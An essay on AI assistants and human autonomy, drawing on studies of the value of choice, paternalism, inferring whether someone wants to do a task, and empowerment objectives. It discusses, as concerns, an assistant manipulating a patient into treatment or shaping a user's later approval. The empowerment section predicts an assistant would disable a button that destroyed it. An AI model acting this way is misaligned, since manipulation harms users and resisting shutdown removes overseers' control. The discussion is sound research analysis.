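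Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people bet on quiz answers. Participants looked briefly at questions from their own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then repeatedly chose between winning $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and winning $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly. By their own estimates, betting on themselves offered the higher expected earnings in 56.4 per cent of choices, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of the expected earnings from these bets to bet on themselves.

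People differed a good deal in how much they would pay to rely on themselves, and the price affected their choices. In a working paper on the experiment, Owens and colleagues report that participants almost always took the better bet when the two chances were more than 20 percentage points apart. The most common premium was zero, and a few people would pay to depend on their partner instead.

Someone who bets on his own answer also has to answer the question, so this experiment partly measures whether people like to rely on their own performance. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) came closer to measuring the value of choosing itself. Fifty people chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape paid £10, and in others the wrong one cost £10. No rule connected the shapes to the money, so everybody was right half the time. Participants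 could let an adviser, which they knew was an algorithm, choose for them after seeing its success rate and fee.

Delegating was the better option in half the trials, but participants did it in only about 29 per cent. They failed to delegate in nearly half the trials where they should have, but delegated in only about 5 per cent of the trials where they should not have.

In the rounds with gains, a participant's own guess was worth £5 on average, but participants delegated half the time only when the adviser's choice was worth £8.15. Since guessing took almost no effort, this puts a, the value of making the choice oneself, at about £3.15. Part of that was overconfidence, because participants believed they were right about 57 per cent of the time. After allowing for this belief, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found a premium of £2.50 in the rounds with gains and £3.53 in the rounds with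 losses. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they were delegating, so they seem to have known that keeping control was costing them money.

Scanlon's reasons don't explain this very well. A guess between two meaningless shapes shows nothing about a person's taste, and letting an algorithm make it brings little shame. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people have come to find choice rewarding because choosing usually gets them what suits them and teaches them what works. If so, the participants were following a useful habit in a situation where it didn't help them, and some might, on reflection, rather have had the money. An assistant shouldn't assume that everyone who wants to keep a decision values making it for its own sake. Bets of £10 also don't show what people would pay to choose their own job.

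In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira and colleagues ran experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate three possible motives for wanting to make one's own decisions: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect. This suggests that handing a decision to an AI won't feel much better than handing it to a person, since people who want to rely on themselves have no more reason to rely on a machine.

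Giving people a little control may sometimes be enough to get them to accept an algorithm's help. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites earlier research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have some small effect on the result. A designer could use this to make a good tool acceptable, but could also add a dial that does almost nothing, so that people who wanted to make the decision would only feel that they had.

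### When people would rather not choose

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed interviews with nine American and ten French parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents made that decision in the American hospitals, while in the French ones the doctors made it and took the parents' consent for granted.

The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, the French doctors told parents less, and the American parents saw more changes of medical staff. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three laboratory studies in which people imagined being such parents and either made the choice or had the doctors make it. According to Medical Xpress (2009), those who chose were more confident that the decision was the best one, but they felt worse. Botti and colleagues think that people feel a terrible outcome more intensely when they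 see themselves as its cause.

In the formula, a is negative for these parents, because having made the decision themselves leaves them even worse off. An assistant that insisted on leaving the decision to them, on the grounds that autonomy is good for people, would be cruel. But it couldn't safely take the decision away, because participants also disliked having the doctors choose for them.

In the last laboratory study, people felt better when the doctors described withdrawing treatment as "the only thing to do". An adviser might therefore help by firmly recommending an option that the parents only have to accept. For the babies in the interviews, the doctors' description would have been close to the truth, since continuing treatment offered only a slightly better chance of survival, and with severe brain damage. If there were a real alternative, an assistant that used the same words would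 be deceiving the parents and making the decision without telling them.

### Goals written by an AI

Many decisions have value only if the person who makes them also carries them out. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. One group then wrote three personal goals each. For each person in the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on what that person had written, and the person retyped them word for word.

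The AI's goals scored 4.69 out of 5 on the standard checklist of whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date, compared with 3.70 for the goals people had written themselves. But people felt less ownership of the AI's goals, rating it 4.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.22 for their own. They were also less committed to the AI's goals, at 4.53 compared with 6.05.

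Two weeks later, 332 of the participants answered a second survey. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8 per cent said they had taken some action on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of those who had received goals written by the AI. Those who had written their own also remembered their goals more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

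If this holds generally, letting an AI choose removes less of what Scanlon calls the predictive value of choice than it seems to. An AI may pick a better exercise plan than a person would pick for herself and still get a worse result, because she doesn't follow it. The problem should be smaller for decisions that require little from her afterwards, such as which pension fund to pay into.

The experiment doesn't show what would happen with an AI that knew its user well. GPT-5.2 had only one short text to go on, and participants felt that its goals reflected what they truly wanted less than their own goals did (4.92 compared with 6.30). Chi and colleagues attribute this gap to the loss of ownership, but the causation could also run the other way, since people may disown a goal because it is wrong for them. Participants rated ownership and how well the goals reflected what they wanted in the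 same session, so the ratings alone don't establish which caused the other. They also couldn't edit or reject the goals, as they could with most real assistants. In Chi and colleagues' analysis, ownership accounted for about a third of the difference in whether people acted.

The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with little confidence in their abilities than among confident people. Chi and colleagues expect less confident people to be the most likely to ask an AI for help, so an assistant that wrote goals for everyone who asked might do the most harm to people who ask often.

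### Overriding people for their own good

An assistant that orders a man's dinner at his request is not being paternalistic, but it would be if he asked for steak and it ordered fish instead to protect his heart.

Scanlon thinks a law that restricts people for their own good is likely to seem justified when they would otherwise risk a very serious loss, when the circumstances make their own choices a poor protection against it, when choosing for themselves has little demonstrative value to them, and when so many people tend to choose wrongly that the law doesn't mark out any group as inferior. He thinks he loses almost nothing by being made to wear a seat belt, but he knows that others resent it. He says such resentment is strongest when a law treats people as incompetent although they merely value different things from the majority.

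An assistant that overrides its principal will often fail the last condition. A seat-belt law applies to every driver, but an assistant that cancels one man's steak order has passed judgement on him in particular. Greater accuracy doesn't fix this, and it makes interference more tempting, because a very accurate assistant can nearly always point out that its choice would protect the man better than his own.

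Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects to paternalism on grounds that don't depend on who chooses better. She criticizes Russell's preference-satisfying machine by imagining that she declines a medical treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. The machine might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it.

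Wright follows Kant, who held that people can act for moral reasons as well as to satisfy their inclinations, and that others must respect this capacity. If a frightened patient refused treatment, a Kantian assistant would assume that she has made her own happiness one of her ends and needs the treatment to achieve it, but not that she has chosen the treatment. It would respect her refusal first and help her with her fear second. Wright thinks a preference-satisfying machine would reverse these priorities. It would help her overcome her fear so that she took the treatment quietly, and would value her choice only as a means to her overall good. Wright worries that such machines might, in the long run, make people into "happy animals".

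The best reply is that people can prefer to make a choice themselves, as the novelist prefers to write his own book. If Wright would rather agree to the treatment than be tricked into it, the machine has a reason to let her choose even when choosing brings her no other benefit. The experiments on decision rights suggest that many people have this kind of preference. Wright anticipates part of this reply, and answers that a machine that knew she hated manipulation would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. Her comparison has some basis, since Russell himself compared the machine to a parent when he explained why it might leave people to tie their own shoelaces.

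The reply shows that such a machine can value choice for its own sake, but it treats choice as one good among others, which can be outweighed. Suppose Wright's preferences make having the treatment worth 100, going without it worth 40, and making the decision herself worth 30. If she refuses and the machine accepts her refusal, she gets 70. If it tricks her into the treatment, she gets 100, so it tricks her unless she dislikes being tricked enough to make up the difference. A person who placed no value on choosing, like many of those who bet on quiz answers, would have even less protection, though on Wright's view that person's refusal deserves the same respect as anyone else's.

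Russell's machine has another reason to hold back. It can never be certain what people want, so it should ask them. But as Wright notes, its reason to ask is stronger when it is more uncertain. As the machine learns what a person wants, this reason weakens, and it is left to value her making the choice only as much as she does.

One difficulty for the Kantian assistant is knowing when a refusal expresses someone's will, since a delirious patient's may not. Another is helping the frightened patient with her fear without wearing her down. Both assistants would try to calm her, though, and they would act differently only if she still refused. A designer could copy the Kantian assistant on this point alone, by building an assistant that weighs everything when deciding what to advise but has no authority to treat a competent patient who refuses, however much good the treatment would do her.

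Medicine in most Western countries has moved towards such a rule. Botti and colleagues say the usual argument for it is that patients know better than doctors how much risk they will accept and what quality of life they want. An AI may come to know these things as well as the patients do. Patients who still wanted the right to refuse would then need an argument more like Wright's.

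## How an AI can tell what a person wants to do without help

An assistant can leave the novel to the novelist only if it knows that he wants to write it himself, and he may never have said so. People say they want a novel, a smooth table or a week in Lisbon, but they seldom say who should do the work, partly because until recently nobody else was likely to do it for them.

### What a request leaves out

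Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe a woman, Trina, whose neighbour has put up a full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's David in plain view of her kitchen window. To hide it, she wants to have a tree planted in her garden by the end of the day. The only trees she thinks she can get are bonsais. If somebody offered to plant a bonsai for her, at no cost and out of everyone's way, she wouldn't care whether he did.

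Many philosophers hold that if a person wants something to happen, her desire will be satisfied if it happens, no matter how. Grant and Phillips-Brown think Trina is a counterexample. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, but Trina has no inclination to have the bonsai planted. No competing desire explains this, because she would lose nothing by having it planted. So the bonsai wouldn't satisfy her desire, even though she would have had a tree planted. Grant and Phillips-Brown call desires like hers *ways-specific*, because only certain ways of getting the thing will satisfy them. Authorship goals are ways-specific too, so a ghostwritten manuscript wouldn't satisfy the novelist's desire.

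Trina told the truth when she said she wanted a tree, but she left out part of what she wanted. Grant and Phillips-Brown think that reports of desires are usually like this, true but incomplete. A man who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, also tells the truth when he says he lives in Paris, though he could be more specific. Someone who lives just outside the city would have to take the same statement back if corrected. If an assistant asks the novelist whether he really wants a novel about his town, he will honestly say yes, and the assistant still won't know who should write it.

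Some philosophers reply that the bonsai satisfies Trina's desire but leaves Trina herself dissatisfied. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer that people work for things that will never make them feel satisfied, such as being remembered after they die. On either view, an assistant that plants the bonsai has done nothing useful for her.

An assistant can test whether a person wants to do something herself by offering her the result by another route and seeing whether she takes it. It should make the offer before it does the work. A visitor who sent a group of mathematicians an AI's proof of their problem found out too late that they wanted to solve it themselves.

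### Slow work that looks like bad work

Suppose a woman spends a weekend sanding a table by hand while an electric sander lies in the cupboard. She may enjoy sanding, be afraid that the machine will gouge the wood, or not know the sander is there. If she enjoys the work, she won't want an assistant to finish it overnight, but otherwise she might be delighted to find it done.

If she had no sander, she would have to sand by hand whether or not she wanted to, so watching her would reveal even less. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a perfectly rational person behaves the same way no matter what speed she prefers, so an observer can't learn her preference from what she does.

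*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring people's goals from their behaviour. The usual methods assume that people choose the best means to their goals, apart from random mistakes. If such a method also assumes that all goals concern results, the only explanation it can give for the woman's weekend is that she wants a smooth table and is bad at getting one.

This error can make the assistant more eager to take over. Suppose the novelist spends a year on three chapters, perhaps because he is enjoying himself, and the assistant cuts its estimate of his chance of finishing from 0.6 to 0.4. The authorship value needed to justify leaving the book to him then rises from 15 to 27.5. The actual value is only 20, so the assistant would write the book even if it knew exactly how much he wanted to be the author.

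*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't work out what a person wants from her behaviour alone. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes her skill, biases and mistakes. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The woman may want a smooth table and plan badly, or want to sand by hand and plan well. She may even want a rough table and reliably choose the worst way to get one. Watching her for longer won't settle which is true, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

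Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior doesn't rule out the absurd ones either. The explanation that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler still. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, each for its own sake. An assistant that believed this last explanation would treat everything she does as an authorship goal and would not help her with any of it.

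Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's goals or planning that it can't get from observation alone. People routinely make such assumptions about one another, and often agree about who is being irrational. One sensible assumption is that someone who knows about a good tool, trusts it and could easily use it, but keeps working by hand, probably wants to work by hand. This will sometimes be wrong, because people also do things out of habit. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that no model of how people's preferences lead to their actions will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in narrow domains.

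Asking her still requires an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour that the assistant has to interpret. But the assistant only has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which is much safer than assuming they never spend a weekend inefficiently on purpose.

### How much a refusal shows

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a man wants to write his novel himself and a 0.7 probability that he only wants the novel to exist. With the same payoffs as before, a novel written by the assistant is worth 10 to him. Standing back is worth 13 if he wants to write it himself and 1 if he doesn't.

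Let q be the probability that he wants to write it. On average, standing back is worth

13q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 12q,

which is more than 10 when q is above 0.75. At 0.3 it is worth only 4.6, so an assistant that had to act at once would write the book.

Instead, the assistant offers to write the first chapter, and he declines. Suppose that someone who wants to write the book himself declines such an offer with probability 0.9, and anyone else with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

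q = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66.

The refusal has more than doubled the probability but left it below 0.75. If he declines a second offer, and the two refusals are independent given what he wants, the probability rises to 0.243/0.271, or about 0.90, and the assistant should then stand back.

It could also have asked him. If he gives an honest and definite answer, he gets 13 when he wants to write the book and 10 when he doesn't, which averages 10 + 3q.

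| What the assistant has seen | Probability he wants to write it | Stand back | Write the book | Ask, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 4.6 | 10 | 10.9 |
| One refusal | 0.66 | 8.9 | 10 | 12.0 |
| Two refusals | 0.90 | 11.8 | 10 | 12.7 |

After one refusal, asking is worth about 2 units more than the best the assistant could do without asking. That is a fifth of what the finished novel is worth to him, and few people would find one question that annoying. Before the first offer or after the second refusal, asking is worth only about 0.9 units more, because the assistant is then less likely to be wrong if it doesn't ask.

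The second refusal changes the probability so much only because of the independence assumption. If he declined the first offer because he thinks AI writes badly, he will probably decline the second for the same reason. In the extreme case, where everyone who declines once would always decline, the probability stays at 0.66 after the second refusal. The assistant would learn more by changing the offer. It could ask whether he would like a human ghostwriter whose work he admires, since a low opinion of AI writing gives him no reason to decline that.

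The calculation also treats the assistant's choice as final. In practice, if the assistant wrongly stands back, a man who only wants the book can say so next week. Suppose his loss from the delay is 1 unit instead of 9. A would-be author still loses 3 if the assistant wrongly writes the book, so standing back is better when 3q is greater than 1 − q, which means q is above 0.25. The assistant should then wait even before it has seen any refusals.

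### Which tasks people keep for themselves

The probabilities in the example are invented, but several studies have looked at which tasks people want to keep and why. Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, argue that people who identify with an activity resist machines that do it for them, because they could no longer credit the result to themselves. In one experiment, 338 Dutch students wrote for five minutes about either cycling culture or flowers. They then imagined buying a bicycle and chose whether they would add a battery to assist their pedalling, at no extra cost. Of those who had written about flowers, 78 per cent chose the battery, compared with 66 per cent of those who had written about cycling.

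In another study, 305 Americans chose between an ordinary fishing rod and one that hooked fish by itself. The automatic rod was chosen by 61 per cent of the comparison group, but by only 45 per cent of people who had imagined that fishing was an important part of who they were, although they weren't very good at it. Participants generally expected the automatic rod to catch more fish, so an AI that assumed people cared only about the number of fish would have misjudged the second group. Leung and colleagues found that the wish to credit the catch to themselves explained the difference between the groups, while expertise, enjoyment and the expected catch did not. Their measure of that wish combined knowing that one's own skill had caught the fish with feeling proud and taking credit, so it doesn't fully separate wanting to catch the fish oneself from wanting to be admired for it.

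An assistant has to know which part of the work matters to a person, and on which occasions, not just that the person is a keen cyclist or baker. When participants imagined being keen cyclists, 57 per cent took the free battery for a bicycle they would ride on weekend excursions, but 80 per cent took it for one they would ride to work. People who imagined being keen bakers were much less willing than others to borrow a machine that baked the whole loaf (an average of 0.12 compared with 1.52, on a scale from −3 to 3), but almost as willing to borrow one that only kneaded the dough (1.08 compared with 1.25).

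The cycling figures also suggest that refusals can be weaker evidence than in the example. Among the cyclists, 43 per cent of the weekend riders and 20 per cent of the commuters turned down the battery. With those rates in place of 0.9 and 0.2, one refusal would raise the probability from 0.3 to only 0.48, and passing 0.75 would take three independent refusals. However, a novelist's refusal of a finished book should be easier to predict, because he would give up more by accepting it than a cyclist gives up by accepting a battery she can leave switched off.

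Most of these studies asked people to imagine a situation, but one followed 150 American car owners who could drive a manual car. Those who had identified more strongly as drivers a few months earlier were more likely to own a manual, even after Leung and colleagues controlled for their skill and their opinions of manual and automatic gearboxes.

At work, people have many other reasons to refuse help. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to build a database called WORKBank. The workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted an AI to do particular tasks for them if it could do them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks, but for only 17.1 per cent of those in arts, design and media. Several people in that sector said they would welcome help with their workflow but wanted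 to create the content themselves.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28, not much stronger than the correlation with fear of losing their jobs (−0.22). In recorded interviews, 28 per cent of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy or capability, 23 per cent feared it would replace them, and only 16.3 per cent objected that it lacked human qualities. This last group included the people who wanted to keep creative control. An assistant would therefore usually be wrong to treat a refusal at work as a sign of an authorship goal.

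*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also found that trust in the AI mattered more than the fear of losing something worth doing. Its 289 participants, all Americans who had used AI, rated on a scale from 0 to 4 how much of a task an AI should do. The averages ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel, with creative work at 1.93. Ratings were 0.47 higher for each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, but only 0.08 lower for each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling.

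It made no measurable difference whether the results of a task affected a person's identity or long-term well-being. Leung and colleagues asked a different question, whether people saw themselves as cyclists or cooks, so their findings don't necessarily contradict this one. For example, the result of a tax return can matter a great deal to someone who doesn't see doing taxes as part of who he is.

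Distrust should become less common as AI improves, and refusals would then be better evidence of authorship goals. If people who only want the novel to exist declined the assistant's offer with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2, a single refusal would raise the probability of an authorship goal from 0.3 to 0.89. Old refusals can mislead for the same reason. Someone who turned down an AI's help in early 2025 may have thought it wasn't good enough yet.

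People also want control when a mistake could hurt someone. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to rank four household robots. One acted on its own, one learned from the user's demonstrations, a hired operator steered the third from a distance, and the user steered the fourth. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly preferred the two robots that nobody steered. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves. One participant explained that they trusted only themselves in that situation.

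Participants also most often ranked steering the robot themselves first for playing a board game with an ill mother while they were away, but for different reasons. People who worry about allergies might happily let a robot with a perfect safety record do the job. For the board game, one participant cared about "which robot best represents me", and a robot that was safer or played better wouldn't help with that. A ranking alone doesn't show which kind of reason a person has.

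An assistant might try letting people set the amount of help themselves instead of inferring it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people guided a robot arm with a joystick. When the researchers fixed the level of assistance, more assistance shortened the arm's path to the object but made people feel less in control. Participants then got a dial running from 0, where they did all the steering, to 1, where the robot chose the direction. In 53.6 per cent of 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5.

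This may reflect the dial's default rather than a preference for sharing the work equally. The dial always started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials, people didn't change it during the task. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point may have influenced people, and that using the dial while steering may have been too much trouble. Designers who use such a setting to learn how much help people want may have the same problem.

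### Asking for help and regretting it

A person may ask for something that conflicts with what the assistant knows he wants. Suppose the novelist has declined help twice, so the assistant puts the probability that he wants to write the book himself at 0.90. At one in the morning, stuck on the last chapter, he tells it to write the ending.

He may be tired and likely to regret this tomorrow. But he may also have changed his mind, or he may be admitting for the first time that he lost the ambition years ago, though he kept telling people about it. Suppose the probability of such a request on a bad night is 0.3 for a man who wants to write the book himself and 0.8 for one who only wants it finished. The probability that this man wants to write it himself then falls from 0.90 to about 0.76. Because this is so close to the threshold of 0.75, a question is again worth about 2 units, and the assistant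 should check that he means it.

If he says yes, the assistant should normally write the ending. His request is evidence of what he wants, but it is also an instruction about his own book, and he has the right to make that decision. The assistant would be paternalistic to refuse because it thought it knew his deeper wishes, and it might be wrong about them.

People seem to hand over more than they intend to. Anthropic (2025) had an AI interview 125 people in creative professions, and all of them mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work. Many described moments when AI had made the creative decisions, including an artist who said 60 per cent came from AI and 40 per cent from their own ideas. In interviews with 1,000 workers from a range of occupations, 65 per cent described AI's main role as working with them rather than doing tasks for them. When Anthropic analysed how people used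 its model Claude, it put only 47 per cent of tasks in that category. Some of this gap may not be real, because the two samples were different and people may rework AI's output after a conversation ends.

An assistant that does whatever the person will approve of afterwards can still serve them badly, because people can approve of something straight away and regret it later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Claude and found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This may be because short-term ratings are a poor measure, or because people have a lasting wish to defer to the AI, and it isn't possible to tell which from the ratings.

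Waiting longer for the novelist's verdict doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the assistant writes the ending, and a year later he is glad to see his book in the shops. If it had persuaded him to go to bed instead, he might have finished the book himself in the autumn and been just as glad a year later. If he would approve of either course once he had lived with it, the assistant can't use his approval to choose between them. He might also regret either one. An assistant that aimed at his later approval would also have a reason to influence it, just as it might tamper with his desires.

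The assistant can avoid much of this by asking at the start what it should do on such a night. The novelist might tell it to remind him of his plan, wait until the next day, and then write the passage if he still wants it. The delay would protect him from one bad evening without tying him to an ambition he had given up, and it wouldn't be paternalistic, because he would have chosen it himself. If he wanted a stricter rule, under which the assistant never wrote a sentence for him no matter what he said, it should ask how he could cancel the rule. He might decide that two requests on consecutive mornings would be enough.

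Such a question has to be specific. Almost anyone would say yes to "Do you want help with your novel?" The assistant could more usefully ask whether he would be content if a ghostwriter handhim exactly the book he would have written, and whether his answer is the same for the research, the plot and the spelling. The experience with the dial suggests that the assistant shouldn't preselect an answer. It also shouldn't expect him to volunteer his conditions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* described how they would want an AI to do a task, and only 8.8 per cent of the usable answers explicitly kept a review, a choice or the final decision for the person.

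An assistant that asked about every task, down to each email, would be a nuisance and wouldn't save much time. A question worth 2 units for the novel is worth 0.02 for a task that matters a hundredth as much, so there the assistant should rely on what people usually want. It can also ask once about a whole kind of task, such as letters to friends, and apply the answer until something changes.

His answers are still predictions about work he hasn't done. In the second year he may discover that he loves inventing plots and can't stand writing dialogue. The assistant should ask him again then, preferably in the daytime.

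## Ways of helping that leave the task to the person

The novelist has told the assistant that he wants to write the book himself, but not how it can help. Some researchers have looked for kinds of help that are useful whatever the person wants. Others have studied when to help someone who is stuck, and how much to tell them.

### Giving people more options

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects aside and let the person walk. Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that would clear the way without guessing where the person was going, so they trained it to increase the person's *empowerment*.

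Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. More exactly, it is the largest amount of information that those actions can carry about a later state of the world:

empowerment in state s = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here A is what the person does over the next few steps, and S′ is the state afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, which is how many bits knowing A removes from the uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the available actions, so the measure depends on what the person could do, regardless of what they want.

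Suppose a man can press one of four buttons, and each reliably takes him to a different room. If he is equally likely to press any of them, an observer who learns which one he pressed gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about where he will be. If all four buttons take him to the same room, the observer gains no information, and the man's empowerment is 0. Empowerment also falls when the buttons are unreliable. Two buttons that always work give him 1 bit, but if each takes him to the other's room one time in ten, he has only about 0.53 bits.

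Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. They compared the empowerment assistant with one that tried to infer the person's goal. When the person started in the centre with a block on every side, the goal-inferring assistant always succeeded if it considered only two goals and one was right. If the right goal was missing from its list, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time. Sometimes it put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside the block forever, which gave the assistant no further clue about the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed about twice as many steps as with an assistant that had inferred the goal from a short list that included the right one.

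They then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could change their commands. Computing empowerment exactly takes too long during a game, so the copilot roughly approximated it by the spread of positions the craft would reach under random actions. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training had rewarded empowerment, and 17 per cent when it hadn't. The empowerment copilot also kept the craft steadier.

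However, when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. Hovering scores higher on empowerment than landing because a hovering craft can still go anywhere. Many achievements, like landing, use up options. The novelist could turn a blank page into any novel, and every chapter he finishes rules out some of them.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent the family from having one. Their assistant maximizes *effective empowerment*, which measures how much influence a person's actions have when they behave as usual, rather than the most influence they could have. This is easier to estimate in complicated settings. In the cooking game Overcooked,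 the assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in a pot before adding one itself, although another pot was nearly full. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. The cook was simulated, and Myers and colleagues didn't test the method on real people.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, more effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well the person does on average. One assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. The average covers all the goals the person might have had, so the result guarantees very little for someone who has wanted one particular thing for years.

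### Stopping where the decisions start

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. They reasoned that writing predictable lines gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write those lines and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

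To train the assistant, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how probable the next stretch of text was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, which was 1/16 (0.0625) in the version that people tried. If each of the next words had a probability of 0.9, the assistant would write 26 of them, because 0.9²⁶ is about 0.065 and one more word would take the total below the threshold. If the next word had a probability of only 0.05, it would write nothing.

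Eighteen people used this assistant and a more talkative one without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent preferred the less talkative one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and people accepted a larger share of them. A simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems was on average 192 per cent higher with this assistant than with one that had ordinary training on the same programs.

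This division of labour suits a programmer who wants to design the program and finds the rest tedious, but not a beginner, who needs to practise writing the predictable lines. It also depends on the model's ability to predict being limited. A model with enough information about the novelist might be able to predict his whole next chapter, and would then write it for him. Similarly, parents who correctly foresee that their daughter will choose medicine could make the choice for her.

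A deeper problem is that empowerment does not measure who does the work. Suppose a machine can write any of 1,024 novels at the press of a button. Choosing among them gives a novelist log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment. If an assistant instead coaches him until he can finish either of the two novels he has in mind, he has 1 bit. An assistant that maximized his influence over which book ends up on his desk would therefore build him the machine. Similarly, a robot that carried people down the hallway to wherever they pointed could give them as much empowerment as one that cleared the floor. Du and colleagues' assistant did not have this choice on the grid because it could only move blocks.

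A designer could add to the state a record of who wrote the book, as in the assistance game. The measure would then treat a coached novel and a ghostwritten one as different outcomes, but it would not favor the one the person wants.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also object that empowerment has no clear connection with achieving goals. They propose to measure a person's power by the goals the person could attain. If C is the chance of attaining a particular goal, reduced somewhat for any delay, then with the setting they recommend

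power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals).

Someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who has an even chance of attaining whichever of the four they try for has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as someone who can attain only one goal, but with certainty. An assistant therefore scores higher on this measure when it makes people more likely to succeed at what they attempt, which is much of what a coach does.

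In Heitzig and Potham's small models, the assistant also allows for human error. It offers a moderate number of options, because people choose badly when they have too many. It sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys, in case the order was a mistake. If people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it asks once and then does as they say. It also commits in advance to how it will respond, so people can plan around it, much as they can with fixed rules.

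Some of the predictions are less welcome. The assistant would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help for good. It also might not try to make people less dependent on it. To encourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume that it might break down at any time, which would give it a reason to teach the novelist to edit his own chapters.

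The assistant's designers deliberately gave it no view about which goals a person has, but they mention that likelier goals could be given more weight. If one possible goal is that a person writes his novel himself, and that goal gets most of the weight, the assistant has good reason to coach him. But then the assistant has to find out what he wants, which aiming for empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

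### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that gives one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organize their own work.

The study used small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained only to help the user. Some assistants tried to maximize the user's empowerment, and others tried to infer the user's goal. The study generated 400 layouts and measured whether the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

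| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximized user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range across all conditions is 27 to 96 per cent, and the highest figure comes from a goal-inferring assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. The empowerment assistants disempowered the bystander somewhat more often when they could pull boxes as well as push them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They did so clearly less often when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

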